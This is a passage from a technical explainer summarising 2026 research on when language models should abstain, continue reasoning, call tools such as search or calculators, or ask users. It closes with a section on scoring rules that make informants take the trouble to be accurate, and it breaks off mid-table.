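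*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that models responded to the mention of abstaining rather than to its payoff. The study tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*, so a model should have answered only when its confidence exceeded *t*. With *t* at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of factual questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

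Moon then removed the need for models to estimate their own accuracy. Moon showed each model its earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, the model should give the answer when *t* is 0.5 and withhold it when *t* is 0.9. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring *t* and 1 means following the rule exactly, so better calibration alone would not fix the problem for these models.

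Models' internal workings may explain why they answer when they shouldn't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, without stating any penalties. Just before each reply began, they compared the model's strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start an abstention (for example, with "Unfortunately"). This comparison ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so the models had useful information about which questions were answerable. Yet they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

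The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that favour abstaining act later and often fail to reverse the model's leaning towards an answer. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models leaned towards answering from 30% to 20% on the half of the data held back for testing. It also raised the rate at which they abstained on questions they could have answered from 32% to 42%.

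Amplifying the components a hundredfold worked less well, and the share rose back to about 27%. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so beyond a certain point a larger factor can't strengthen the signal and only obscures what else the model has computed about the question. Nguyen and colleagues did better with a small separate program that made the decision from the components' activity.

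### How far this applies to the strongest models

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models. The overthinking study used two 32-billion-parameter models from early 2025, and the clearest results on stated thresholds and internal components come from even smaller models. The tests that included commercial models used GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, among others, but not Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

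Larger models seem to respond somewhat to stated thresholds. Moon describes a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. In other work that Moon summarises, frontier models chose better between answering and abstaining when researchers posed that decision as a separate problem, which suggests that the models can do the calculation but don't reliably do it while answering.

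Models that are better at single questions don't necessarily ration computation better across an exam. The two DeepSeek-V4 models were the strongest of the seven on single questions, but they lost the most in exams that began with hard questions worth few points.

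## Can a system tell in time that further thinking will not pay?

The stopping rules described earlier need an estimate of how much the next step would improve the answer, and confidence in the present answer doesn't provide one. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of two answers. One is the result of a long multiplication, and working through it again would correct half of the model's errors. The other is the birthplace of a minor official. If the model has misremembered that, more reasoning would correct only one error in fifty. In both cases, more reasoning would also spoil one right answer in fifty. Then

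*gain in accuracy = chance of being wrong × chance of repair − chance of being right × chance of damage*

The gain is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.188 for the multiplication and 0.4 × 0.02 − 0.6 × 0.02 = −0.004 for the birthplace. The model should redo the multiplication if the penalty for the extra computation is below 0.188, but it should not reconsider the birthplace even if there is no penalty.

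### How often more reasoning repairs an answer

Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, measured these chances for two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on GSM8K and MATH-500 problems. They paused each model after every 256 tokens and made it answer. They then compared that answer with its answers after four different 256-token continuations.

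Continuing for another 256 tokens corrected 26.6% of Qwen3's wrong answers and made 1.4% of its right answers wrong. For DeepSeek, the rates were 18.9% and 1.9%. If those averages held at every pause, continuing would raise Qwen3's expected accuracy whenever its chance of being right was below 95%. But the rates varied with the problem set and with how far the reasoning had gone, so a system needs some way to tell which errors more reasoning could fix.

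The best single predictor of whether further thinking would repair a wrong answer was persistence, or how often the model's recent answers matched its current one. Given one wrong answer that at least one continuation repaired and another that none did, persistence ranked the two correctly about two thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. Chu and colleagues also built policies that used such signals to decide which problem should get the next 256 tokens. These did little better than a simpler policy that estimated only whether the current answer was wrong. The policies considered only the immediate gain from those tokens, so they may have undervalued problems that needed several more steps.

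### Where the signals come from

A system can sample several answers to a question and check whether they agree. Vote entropy measures this agreement by applying the entropy formula to the share of samples that give each answer. It is zero when all the samples agree and highest when they all differ. It requires only the final answers, so it works with commercial models that return nothing else. However, the system must generate at least two full answers to use it.

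Token probabilities can be obtained from a single answer. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and low probabilities for the tokens it chose suggest that it was unsure, but they may also mean only that it could have worded the sentence in many ways. Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, compared token probabilities with agreement between samples on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Agreement between two samples ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time, while four measures based on token probabilities did so 66% to 74% of the time. The comparison tested how well these signals detect errors, not how well they predict which errors can be fixed.

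A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing each token. To train one, researchers have the model reason through thousands of problems, make it answer at intervals and grade those answers. The probe then learns to predict the grades. This requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial providers don't have.

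Agreement among samples can also grow when the collective answer changes from right to wrong. Wang, Tsang and Qian (2026), in *AERA*, tracked a 7-billion-parameter model's collective answers to GPQA science questions as the number of samples doubled in stages from 4 to 64. Between stages, the answer changed from wrong to right 42 times and from right to wrong 14 times. In 6 of those 14 cases, the leading answer's share of the votes rose.

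They therefore trained a small network to predict whether more samples would turn a wrong answer into a right one, and drew more only when it predicted they would. On 300 GSM8K questions, this method used 96% fewer tokens than always taking 128 samples, with 92.61% accuracy compared with 93.01%. But it always took at least 4 samples, and stopping at 4 every time would have used about 97% fewer tokens. The result mainly shows that 128 samples are far too many for grade-school arithmetic, and gives little evidence of how well the network identifies the questions that need more than 4.

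### Predicting quality and length together

In *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) train a language model to forecast the quality of its finished answer and the number of tokens still to come. Before choosing each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, including some reserved tokens that it never writes. Their method, ZIP-RC, converts the reserved tokens' scores into a table of probabilities. Each cell gives the probability that the answer's quality, as a separate scorer would grade it, falls in a certain range and that the number of remaining tokens falls in another. The forecast needs no second model and no extra run of the language model.

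Separate forecasts of quality and length would not be enough. Suppose an attempt has an even chance of being right and an even chance of being short. If the short attempts are the right ones, the system can cut off every attempt at the short length without losing any right answers. If the long attempts are the right ones, the same cutoff loses every right answer. The separate forecasts are the same in both cases, but the table is different.

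The system uses the table to compare possible next moves, such as continuing all current attempts, dropping one or starting another. It chooses the move with the highest

*utility = expected quality of the best attempt − β × (α × total tokens + (1 − α) × tokens in the longest attempt)*

Here β sets how heavily the penalty for computation and waiting time counts against quality, and α divides that penalty between the two. The calculation includes the option of stopping attempts at a chosen length, and the system repeats the calculation at intervals as the forecasts change.

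The first term is larger when the possible results are more spread out. If each attempt is equally likely to score 0.9 or 0.1, one attempt scores 0.5 on average and the better of two scores 0.7. If each is equally likely to score 0.55 or 0.45, one attempt again averages 0.5, but the better of two averages only 0.525. A single confidence figure would be the same in both cases.

Manvi and colleagues tested ZIP-RC on three small models and four sets of mathematics problems. The table compares it with majority voting among three samples.

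| Model | AIME 2024, voting | AIME 2024, ZIP-RC | All four sets, voting | All four sets, ZIP-RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.1% | 65.8% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| LFM2-1.2B | 49.6% | 60.9% | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| LFM2-350M | 26.9% | 38.8% | 68.8% | 74.1% |

On a combined measure of computation and waiting time, ZIP-RC's total was 2% higher than voting's with Qwen3 and 12% to 16% lower with the other two models. Waiting time has 90% of the weight in this measure, and ZIP-RC could start up to eight attempts in parallel, so it may have used considerably more computation than voting in these comparisons. The paper also reports savings when only computation is counted.

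The forecasts are much better at the end of an answer than at the start. For Qwen3, they correctly classified 88% of finished answers as right or wrong. Before any reasoning, the forecast differed from the actual distribution by 0.46, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Some of that gap may be noise, because the researchers estimated the actual distribution from 256 attempts per question. The method also depends on the attempts differing from one another.

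### Keeping the forecast separate from the price

Whether a system should keep thinking depends on the price of tokens as well as the forecast gain in accuracy. Suppose a system has a 0.60 chance of being right now and would have a 0.66 chance after another 2,000 tokens. Continuing would gain 0.06 of the value of a right answer. If 1,000 tokens cost 0.002 of that value, continuing would cost 0.004, so the system should continue. If they cost 0.05, continuing would cost 0.10, so it should stop.

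A controller trained directly to maximise accuracy minus cost mixes the two together, and a developer may have to retrain it when the price changes. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, avoid this with a method called BELT. They first train a probe to make four predictions at regular points in the reasoning:

- *Now*: the current answer is right.
- *End*: the answer will be right if the model finishes its reasoning.
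- *Later*: the model will have a right answer at some later point, even if it then abandons it.
- *Same*: the current answer is the one the model would finish with.

A low *Now* with a high *Later* is a reason to continue. If *Now* is high and *Same* is low, the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one if it continues. If *Same* is high, the system can stop even when it doubts the answer, because finishing its reasoning would probably produce the same one.

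The second stage fits a simple weighted formula that uses the predictions, or the probe's internal numbers, to decide whether to stop or continue at a given token price. When the price changes, the developer only has to refit this formula on an ordinary processor or move its threshold. The strongest rival method, OS-Pruner, trained a separate network for each of five prices. On the larger of the two models tested, this took about 55 times as much processor time as training one BELT probe. A new language model still needs a new probe.

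Separating the stages also made training more stable. When the researchers trained the same probe directly on accuracy minus a penalty for computation, it learned either to always stop or to never stop. Once a policy is nearly certain to make one choice, small adjustments hardly change its results, so training gets little signal for correcting it.

They tested BELT on Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-3-7B-Think, using five sets of mathematics problems from outside the training collections. The table compares their recommended version with cutting off all reasoning at a fixed length.

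| Tokens saved | Qwen3, fixed cutoff | Qwen3, BELT | OLMo, fixed cutoff | OLMo, BELT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 66.7% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| 40% | 58.9% | 67.1% | 70.7% | 81.0% |
| 50% | 55.4% | 65.1% | 65.8% | 79.0% |
| 60% | 50.4% | 61.8% | 60.3% | 75.1% |
| 70% | 44.1% | 55.5% | 53.9% | 65.7% |

BELT saved 41% of Qwen3's tokens and 51% of OLMo's with no loss of accuracy. Beyond those levels, the accuracy losses grew quickly. For Qwen3, raising the savings from 60% to 70% lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

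With a one-point loss of accuracy allowed, BELT's predictions increased token savings by 9 to 17 percentage points compared with a policy that used only *Now* and the length of the reasoning so far. Chu and colleagues found almost no benefit from prediction, but their policies used visible signals and predicted 256 tokens ahead, whereas BELT uses internal states to predict how the whole line of reasoning will turn out.

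The probes were trained only on mathematics, yet they also worked on programming problems and, for OLMo, in two text-based games. In ScienceWorld, BELT removed 85% of the thinking without lowering the score. In ALFWorld, where thinking raises the success rate from 4.5% to 33.6%, the best version removed 20% of the thinking without lowering the success rate, with a margin of error about as large as the reduction.

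A developer may find it easier to set an acceptable loss than a price per token. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) defines the loss as the share of all questions that full reasoning would get right and early stopping gets wrong. Suppose full reasoning gets 80 out of 100 questions right. Early stopping gets four of those wrong, but gets three others right by stopping at a correct answer that the model would later have abandoned. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, while the loss is 4%. The fall in accuracy can't exceed the loss, so limiting the loss also limits the fall.

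*Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses a set of test questions and a target error rate to choose two thresholds, much like Wald's. The system stops above the upper threshold because it is confident, and below the lower threshold because the question looks unsolvable. Meeting an accuracy limit on one set of questions doesn't guarantee meeting it on another, as Ni and colleagues warn about their own results.

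### Dividing samples among many questions

If each sample answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and the system has already taken *m* samples, then one more adds

*p(1 − p)^m*

to the chance of having at least one right answer. The best plan for a shared budget gives each sample in turn to the question where this figure is highest. Consider 12 samples for an easy question (*p* = 0.9), a middling one (0.3) and a nearly hopeless one (0.01).

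| Plan | Easy | Middling | Hopeless | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.80 |
| More for questions whose first two samples disagree | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.87 |
| Best plan if *p* is known | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1.96 |

The middle row shows what Nguyen's method, Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation, would do if the first two samples agreed only on the easy question. The method takes two samples per question, stops where they agree, and splits the remaining budget evenly among the other questions. Two samples can't distinguish the middling question from the hopeless one, so each gets three more.

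The formula also assumes that the system can recognise a right answer when it has one. If it takes a majority vote instead, more samples can lower its accuracy. For example, if a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 30% of the time, a majority vote of three samples is right only 21.6% of the time.

Nguyen tested the method with majority voting on five open models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics and logic questions. At an average of four samples per question, it was 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model, than giving every question four samples. An older method that stops sampling each question once its answers agree did slightly better on the two largest models. At 16 samples per question, the advantage over equal shares disappeared.

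Zuo and Zhu (2026), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, treat allocating compute among questions as a bandit problem, in which a player divides plays among slot machines with unknown payoffs. In each round, their basic algorithm samples one new answer to every open question, and it closes a question when a checker gives one of its answers a high enough score. Easy questions close early, which leaves more compute for the rest.

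With an average of eight samples per question, the algorithm raised the share of MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly at least once by 11.1 percentage points. Giving every question the same number of samples took almost four times as many samples to match that result. But the test used the answer key to check answers, which a deployed system doesn't have. When a trained scorer checked the answers and chose the final one, the gain for the same model was 1.4 points at 16 samples. The larger figure is more relevant to programming, where running tests can often show whether an answer works.

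A question the model can't solve never meets the basic algorithm's stopping condition, so the algorithm keeps sampling answers to it. Zuo and Zhu therefore tried giving more samples to questions with more varied answers. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, this shifted a 1-billion-parameter model's samples away from those it couldn't solve in 500 attempts. The model often gave incomplete or badly formatted responses to such problems, which counted as low entropy. Low entropy was thus a reason to stop because it suggested that the model couldn't solve the problem, whereas in Nguyen's method it suggests that the question is already solved.

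### When uncertainty points the wrong way

Most of these methods use more computation when the model is less certain, on the assumption that it helps more in those cases. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on agents that can try out several actions and compare the results before taking a step. It measured the correlation between the model's token entropy and the benefit of this extra computation. A positive correlation means the extra computation helped more when the model was less certain. The table shows four of the paper's six tasks.

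| Task | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents (HotpotQA) | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| Checking facts (FEVER) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Writing programs (APPS) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| Shopping on a website (WebShop) | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |

The sign of the correlation changes between tasks for the same model, and between models for the same task. Their explanation is that uncertainty has two sources. A programmer may be unsure which of several workable designs is best, and trying them out helps. When someone is unsure because they lack a crucial document, simulating the next steps only relies on the same incomplete information. Each task mixes both kinds of situation, in proportions that depend on what the model already knows. If the correlation is +0.4 in the first kind and −0.4 in the second, their simplified formula gives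 +0.2 overall when a quarter of the situations are of the second kind and −0.2 when three quarters are.

An experiment on HotpotQA only partly supports this. When the researchers put the needed evidence in Qwen3's prompt, the correlation rose from −0.04 to +0.31, as their account predicts. When they restricted the evidence, the correlation rose to +0.12, although their account predicts a fall. The baseline of −0.04 is also far from the −0.33 in the table for the same model and task. The reversals are better established than the explanation for them.

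Li and colleagues built a controller, DIAL, that learns for each model and task whether extra computation is more or less likely to help when a signal such as entropy is high. During a trial period, it picks steps at random, runs the agent from the same point with and without extra computation, and records which does better. It then fits a simple formula to features such as entropy and the number of steps taken. When the researchers reversed the formula's signs, Qwen3's success rate fell from 95% to 58% on HotpotQA and from 50% to 13% on FEVER. The FEVER result was worse than the 37% Qwen3 achieves with no extra computation.

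The mathematics results above are consistent with this, since harder problems in single-question reasoning benchmarks usually benefit more from extra work. Li and colleagues think this is why earlier studies missed the reversal. A developer who moves a stopping rule from mathematics to an agent, or from one model to another, can repeat the random trial before trusting the rule. The trial should include the option of never spending extra computation. With Qwen3, DIAL beat every rival controller in Plancraft, a crafting game where extra computation usually did harm. It succeeded 23% of the time, but the same agent succeeded 30% of the time with no extra computation.

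## When is a tool call worth its price?

Reasoning can only use the text in front of a model and what it learned in training, while a tool call can bring in new information. In the previous section's example of a misremembered birthplace, more reasoning would correct one error in fifty, while a single search would probably find the correct birthplace. But a search can also return something wrong or irrelevant. Like any other step, it is worth making if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the fee, the delay and the extra text the model has to read.

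### A worked example

In November 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each. It also billed the retrieved text at the model's normal input price, which ranged from $10 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra to $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna. The table gives the total price of a search that returns a few extracts (500 tokens) and of one that returns a long page (20,000 tokens). The last column shows how many reasoning tokens could be bought for the price of the short search.

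| Model | Short result | Long page | Reasoning tokens for the price of the short search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.5 cents | 21 cents | 300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.1 cents | 5 cents | 1,100 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.05 cents | 3 cents | 2,100 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.005 cents | 1.2 cents | 20,100 |

If a search raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 90%, and a wrong answer is worth nothing, the search is worth 0.3 times the value of a right answer. With Astra, the short search is then worth its price if a right answer is worth more than 5 cents, and the long page is worth its price if a right answer is worth more than 70 cents. If the search only raises the chance from 95% to 97%, those thresholds rise to 75 cents and $10.50.

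Searching is worth more when wrong answers do harm. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one loses $2, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 3 cents. The short search is then worth its price if it raises accuracy by more than half a point, and the long page if it raises accuracy by more than 7 points.

The retrieved tokens cost more than the fee once a result exceeds 1,000 tokens on Astra or 100,000 on Luna. An agent may also send the same page back to the model at every later step. Even at OpenAI's discounted price for repeated text, sending the long page to Astra ten more times would add 20 cents, not counting any charge for storing it.

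### Need, utility and affordability

*To Call or Not to Call* breaks the decision to call a tool into three parts. *Need* is whether the model would do badly without the tool. *Utility* is the model's score with the tool minus its score without it. *Affordability* is whether that difference justifies the price or, if the budget is, say, 50 calls, whether the question is among the 50 that would gain most. A call can't improve an answer that would already be perfect, and it may not improve a poor one, because the tool may return nothing useful or the model may misuse the result.

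The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and six open models on three sets of questions, where the tool was web search, and three sets of calculations, where it was a calculator. They ran every question without the tool, with a required tool call, and with the model free to choose whether to call it. In the entity task, models described 500 people, places and other things from real ChatGPT conversations, and another model judged what share of their claims was correct. The factual questions had short, known answers. The percentages in the table show how often the models searched.

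| Model and task | Never search | Always search | Model chooses | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, entities | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-5.5, factual questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, entities | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral-3.1-24B, entities | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, entities | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

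Mistral never searched for an entity, although searching every time would have raised its score by 13 points, while Llama searched every time and only 57% of its answers improved. On the factual questions, compulsory searching appears, from the figures, to have corrected 11 in 100 of GPT-5.5's answers and spoiled 19. This net harm may not carry over to normal use, because the researchers limited replies to 512 tokens. They say this limit may understate the value of tools for models that can reason longer about the results.

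The last column also overstates what a perfect chooser could achieve, because it takes the better of two runs for each question. If scores vary at random, the better of two will be higher on average than either run alone, even when searching makes no difference. This probably matters most for GPT-5.5, because the researchers used random sampling for it but not for the open models.

One of the entities was "Sky Blue". Without a search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour, and every claim was correct. When it searched, it got pages about Coventry City, an English football club that plays in sky blue, and a women's team in New Jersey. It wrote about the clubs instead, and its score fell to 0.58.

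A model can also fail even with a tool whose output is always right. On one set of multiplications, Llama-3.2-3B got 17% right by itself and none right with the calculator, yet it called the calculator every time.

Models also struggled when calls had a price. The researchers gave them an imaginary $10,000 for 500 questions and stated the price per call. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose but still overspent. When models had to work out how many calls remained, none kept its spending under control.

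A small classifier that reads a model's internal state could predict the model's need for a tool better than most of the models themselves. When calls were allowed on 40% of the entity questions, using the classifier to choose those questions raised Gemma-3-27B's score from 0.67 to 0.71. Predicting a call's utility was harder, because the classifier would have to anticipate both the tool's output and how the model would use it. Need alone can therefore be a poor guide. On difficult word problems, the classifier directed Mistral to the calculator when it needed help, and Mistral's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43.

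### Calls on easy and unanswerable questions

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, divided grade-school mathematics problems into easy and hard ones for each model by how often it solved them without tools. With tools available, the average accuracy of six commercial and large open models fell from 93% to 86% on the easy problems and rose from 16% to 46% on the hard ones. But the models made almost as many calls on easy problems (0.53 per problem) as on hard ones (0.58). Some of the change in accuracy comes from the sorting, because a few problems were classed as easy or hard only by luck, so both averages would have moved towards the middle even with a useless tool. The call rates don't have this problem, and they suggest that whether these models needed help had little effect on how often they called a tool.

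Searching can make a model less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0%, but reduced correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. Models also used more computation because they searched repeatedly for answers that did not exist.

### One run shows only one outcome

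Researchers can run the same question with and without a tool, but a deployed system runs it only one way. If the system searches and answers correctly, developers can't tell from the log whether it would have been right anyway. A developer who looks only at successful runs may therefore credit the search for answers that the model could have produced without it.

Running a question once with a tool call and once without it only partly shows whether the call helps, because the same model can give different answers on different runs. If a search raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 70%, it takes about 180 runs with the search and 180 without for the difference to reach twice its standard error. An agent that can make or skip each of ten calls also has 1,024 possible combinations of calls.

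In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) used an approximation that takes less computation. They studied an agent that answers questions about images with tools for tasks such as reading text and detecting objects. They made the agent commit to an answer just before and just after each of 15,782 tool calls. Calls changed a wrong answer to a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer to a wrong one 9.9% of the time. The other 78.3% had no immediate effect on the answer. Some of these may have helped later, since cropping an image might not affect the answer until another tool reads the text in the cropped part.

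Liu and colleagues' controller, ToolGate, examines each tool call the agent proposes before it runs. It uses a simple statistical formula based on the text so far, the name of the tool and a few facts such as whether the agent has already used it. They trained it to approve a call only if similar calls had turned a wrong answer into a right one in a run that ended successfully. This criterion misses calls with delayed benefits, so the controller may skip some useful ones.

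A controller trained on other sets of questions cut a 30-billion-parameter agent's tool calls from 2.73 to 1.00 per question and its token use by 36%, while accuracy went from 70.8% to 71.2%. It cut a larger agent's calls from 1.34 to 0.20 per question, and accuracy stayed at about 75%, so most of the larger agent's original calls were probably unnecessary on these tests.

Much of the benefit came from knowing which tool the agent was about to use. When trained on the same kinds of questions as the test, the full controller reached 72.5% accuracy, and a version that considered only the type of tool reached 72.1%, though with more calls. A developer could therefore start by finding which tools rarely help and restricting those. When the agent was asked to judge for itself whether each call was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question and its accuracy fell to 60.0%.

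Blocking a bad result is also safer than relying on the model to ignore it. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues told a model that a detector had failed to find a plainly visible object. The model's probability that the object was there averaged 0.14, compared with 0.99 when the report was accurate. Instructing the model to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the average only to 0.46.

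### Why a good relevance score is not enough

Many systems rank the available tools by relevance to a task. *Scores Are Not Decisions* explains why even a good ranking doesn't say how far down the list to go. If tools contribute separately, one is worth having when

*expected value added ÷ cost ≥ λ*

where λ is the value the system places on each unit of cost (not the information cost from rational inattention). Suppose λ is 0.2. One tool adds 0.6 at a cost of 4 units, and another adds 0.4 at a cost of 1. The first loses 0.2 overall and the second gains 0.2, so the system should take only the second. No cutoff based on the value scores alone can do that, because any cutoff that admits the second tool also admits the first.

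Some tools are highly relevant but useful only in combination. To process a return, for example, an agent may need both the customer's record and the order history. A myopic rule that considers one tool at a time would acquire neither, so the paper's method compares stopping with the best longer list of tools.

The researchers gave each list 1 point if it contained every tool the task required, then subtracted the costs. On 67 retail customer-service tasks with equal prices, their method averaged 0.400. Using a relevance cutoff averaged 0.376, choosing the same number of tools for every task averaged 0.277, and choosing the best list in hindsight averaged 0.513. With widely varying prices, the method scored 0.298 and the relevance cutoff 0.267. So a well-tuned relevance cutoff provided most of the benefit on these tasks, despite the theoretical objection.

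In live runs, the method gave the agent an average of 4.4 of the seven lookup tools. The agent completed 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when it had all seven, a difference that could be due to chance. The method fixes the list of tools before any of them runs, so it can't stop early when the first result answers the question.

### Does knowing the odds help?

*Calibrate-Then-Act* tests whether models make better decisions when given the probabilities. In its question-answering task, searching reduces the reward for a right answer to a fraction γ of its full value, where γ is between 0.1 and 0.65. The model should search if γ times its chance of being right after searching is at least its chance of being right without searching. For example, if γ is 0.5 and the model would be right 58% of the time after searching, it should search when its chance of being right without searching is 29% or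 lower.

The first experiment used a version of Pandora's problem with three boxes, one of which held a prize. Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best policy 94% of the time when it knew each box's probability. With thinking turned off, it did so only 20% of the time even with the probabilities, so it could do the calculation only by reasoning through it. With thinking on but without the probabilities, it followed the best policy 23% of the time. This result is less informative, because nobody can follow the best policy reliably without the probabilities.

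The gain was much smaller on real questions. The model earned an average reward of 0.226 when it never searched, 0.213 when it always searched, and 0.283 when it decided for itself. This rose to 0.293 when the researchers also told it how likely it was to be right. They first had to correct the model's own estimates, because these differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points.

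In a coding task, an agent could check a data file's format before running code, or guess the format and run the code. An agent trained on its reward after penalties for its actions checked first every time, even when the penalty for running code was small. When it received predictions of the format during both training and testing, it guessed more often where the penalty for guessing was small, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

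### Asking the user

Sometimes the missing fact is what the user wants, which only the user knows. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can look for such a fact in old records or ask a person. They assign separate penalties to the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay.

Failed searches make asking a person more attractive. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the fact is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the next search has a 21% chance, after two 14% and after three 8%, because each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the fact. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because it can continue that work while it waits for a reply. When several agents share one person, Wang and colleagues prove that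 no ranking of their questions can be optimal if it scores each agent separately, because every question delays the others.

An agent should also ask more questions when the stakes are higher. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. The same improvement in accuracy therefore justified ten times as much questioning about the disease. A single confidence threshold for both would not account for this difference. The paper's agent estimated how much each possible question would improve its decision and asked only if the improvement outweighed the burden on the user. Across four kinds of task, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

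Asking the user is less valuable if they can easily correct a mistake. A question always takes the user's time, but a correction takes time only if the agent guessed wrong. Suppose a question is a loss of 0.05, a correction is a loss of 0.1, and the agent's guess has a 30% chance of being wrong. Acting first then has an average loss of 0.03, so it is better than asking. If the mistake would permanently delete a file, a loss of 2, acting first has an average loss of 0.6, and asking is better.

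*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that makes this comparison. The agent asked fewer questions when a simulated user could correct its answers, while the other methods tested asked more. In a simulated kitchen, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and did so with about a fifth as many questions.

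Ordinary reasoning models did not handle this trade-off well. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any effort setting above low, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of considering whether it had understood the request. By contrast, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* suggests that deeper reasoning may encourage needless web searches. A developer who raises the effort setting may therefore get more searches and fewer questions to the user, though the two findings come from different tasks.

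## What reward makes an informant take the trouble to be right?

Often one party does the checking and another gains from it, though the calculations so far have treated them as the same party. For example, an investor who wants to know whether a project will succeed may pay an analyst for a forecast. The investor can't see how much research the analyst did, and can judge the forecast only against what happens to the project. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the investor as the principal and the informant (here the analyst) as the agent. Developers face something similar when they train a language model with a reward that depends only on its final answer.

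### Why an honest forecast may be an uninformed one

A scoring rule sets a payment for each combination of forecast and outcome. It is proper if informants expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. The standard example, the quadratic rule, pays 1 minus the squared error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An analyst who gives a project a 0.75 chance of success and reports 0.75 earns 0.94 if it succeeds and 0.44 if it fails, or 0.81 on average. Reporting 0.5 would earn 0.75 either way.

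A proper scoring rule doesn't necessarily make the analyst do any research. An analyst who reports 0.6 without looking is just as honest as one who reports 0.9 after a week's work. Liu and Saona (2026) point out in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* that the analyst has no reason to do research that costs more than it adds to the payment.

Let *G*(*p*) be the expected payment for an honest report at confidence *p*. Effort pays if

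*average G after learning − G before learning ≥ c*

This is the value-of-computation formula again, with the informant's payment in place of the user's payoff. For the quadratic rule, *G*(*p*) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). The check in the running example moves a confidence of 0.6 to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chance. *G* is 0.76 before the check and either 0.91 or 0.79 afterwards, which averages 0.85, so the check earns the informant 0.09 on average. If the check costs the informant 0.1, the informant will skip it and honestly report 0.6. The user, who loses 2 from a wrong answer, would have gained 0.35 on average from the check.

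Doubling every payment doubles the reward for checking, so a principal with enough money could always pay the informant enough to check. It is harder to find the payment rule that gives the strongest incentive to check when every payment must lie between 0 and 1.

### How much credit should "I don't know" earn?

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns *r*. The abstention threshold is then *r*, so *G*(*p*) is the larger of *p* and *r*. The table applies these rewards to the same check.

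| Credit for abstaining (*r*) | Score without checking | Score if confidence rises to 0.9 | Score if it falls to 0.3 | Reward for checking |
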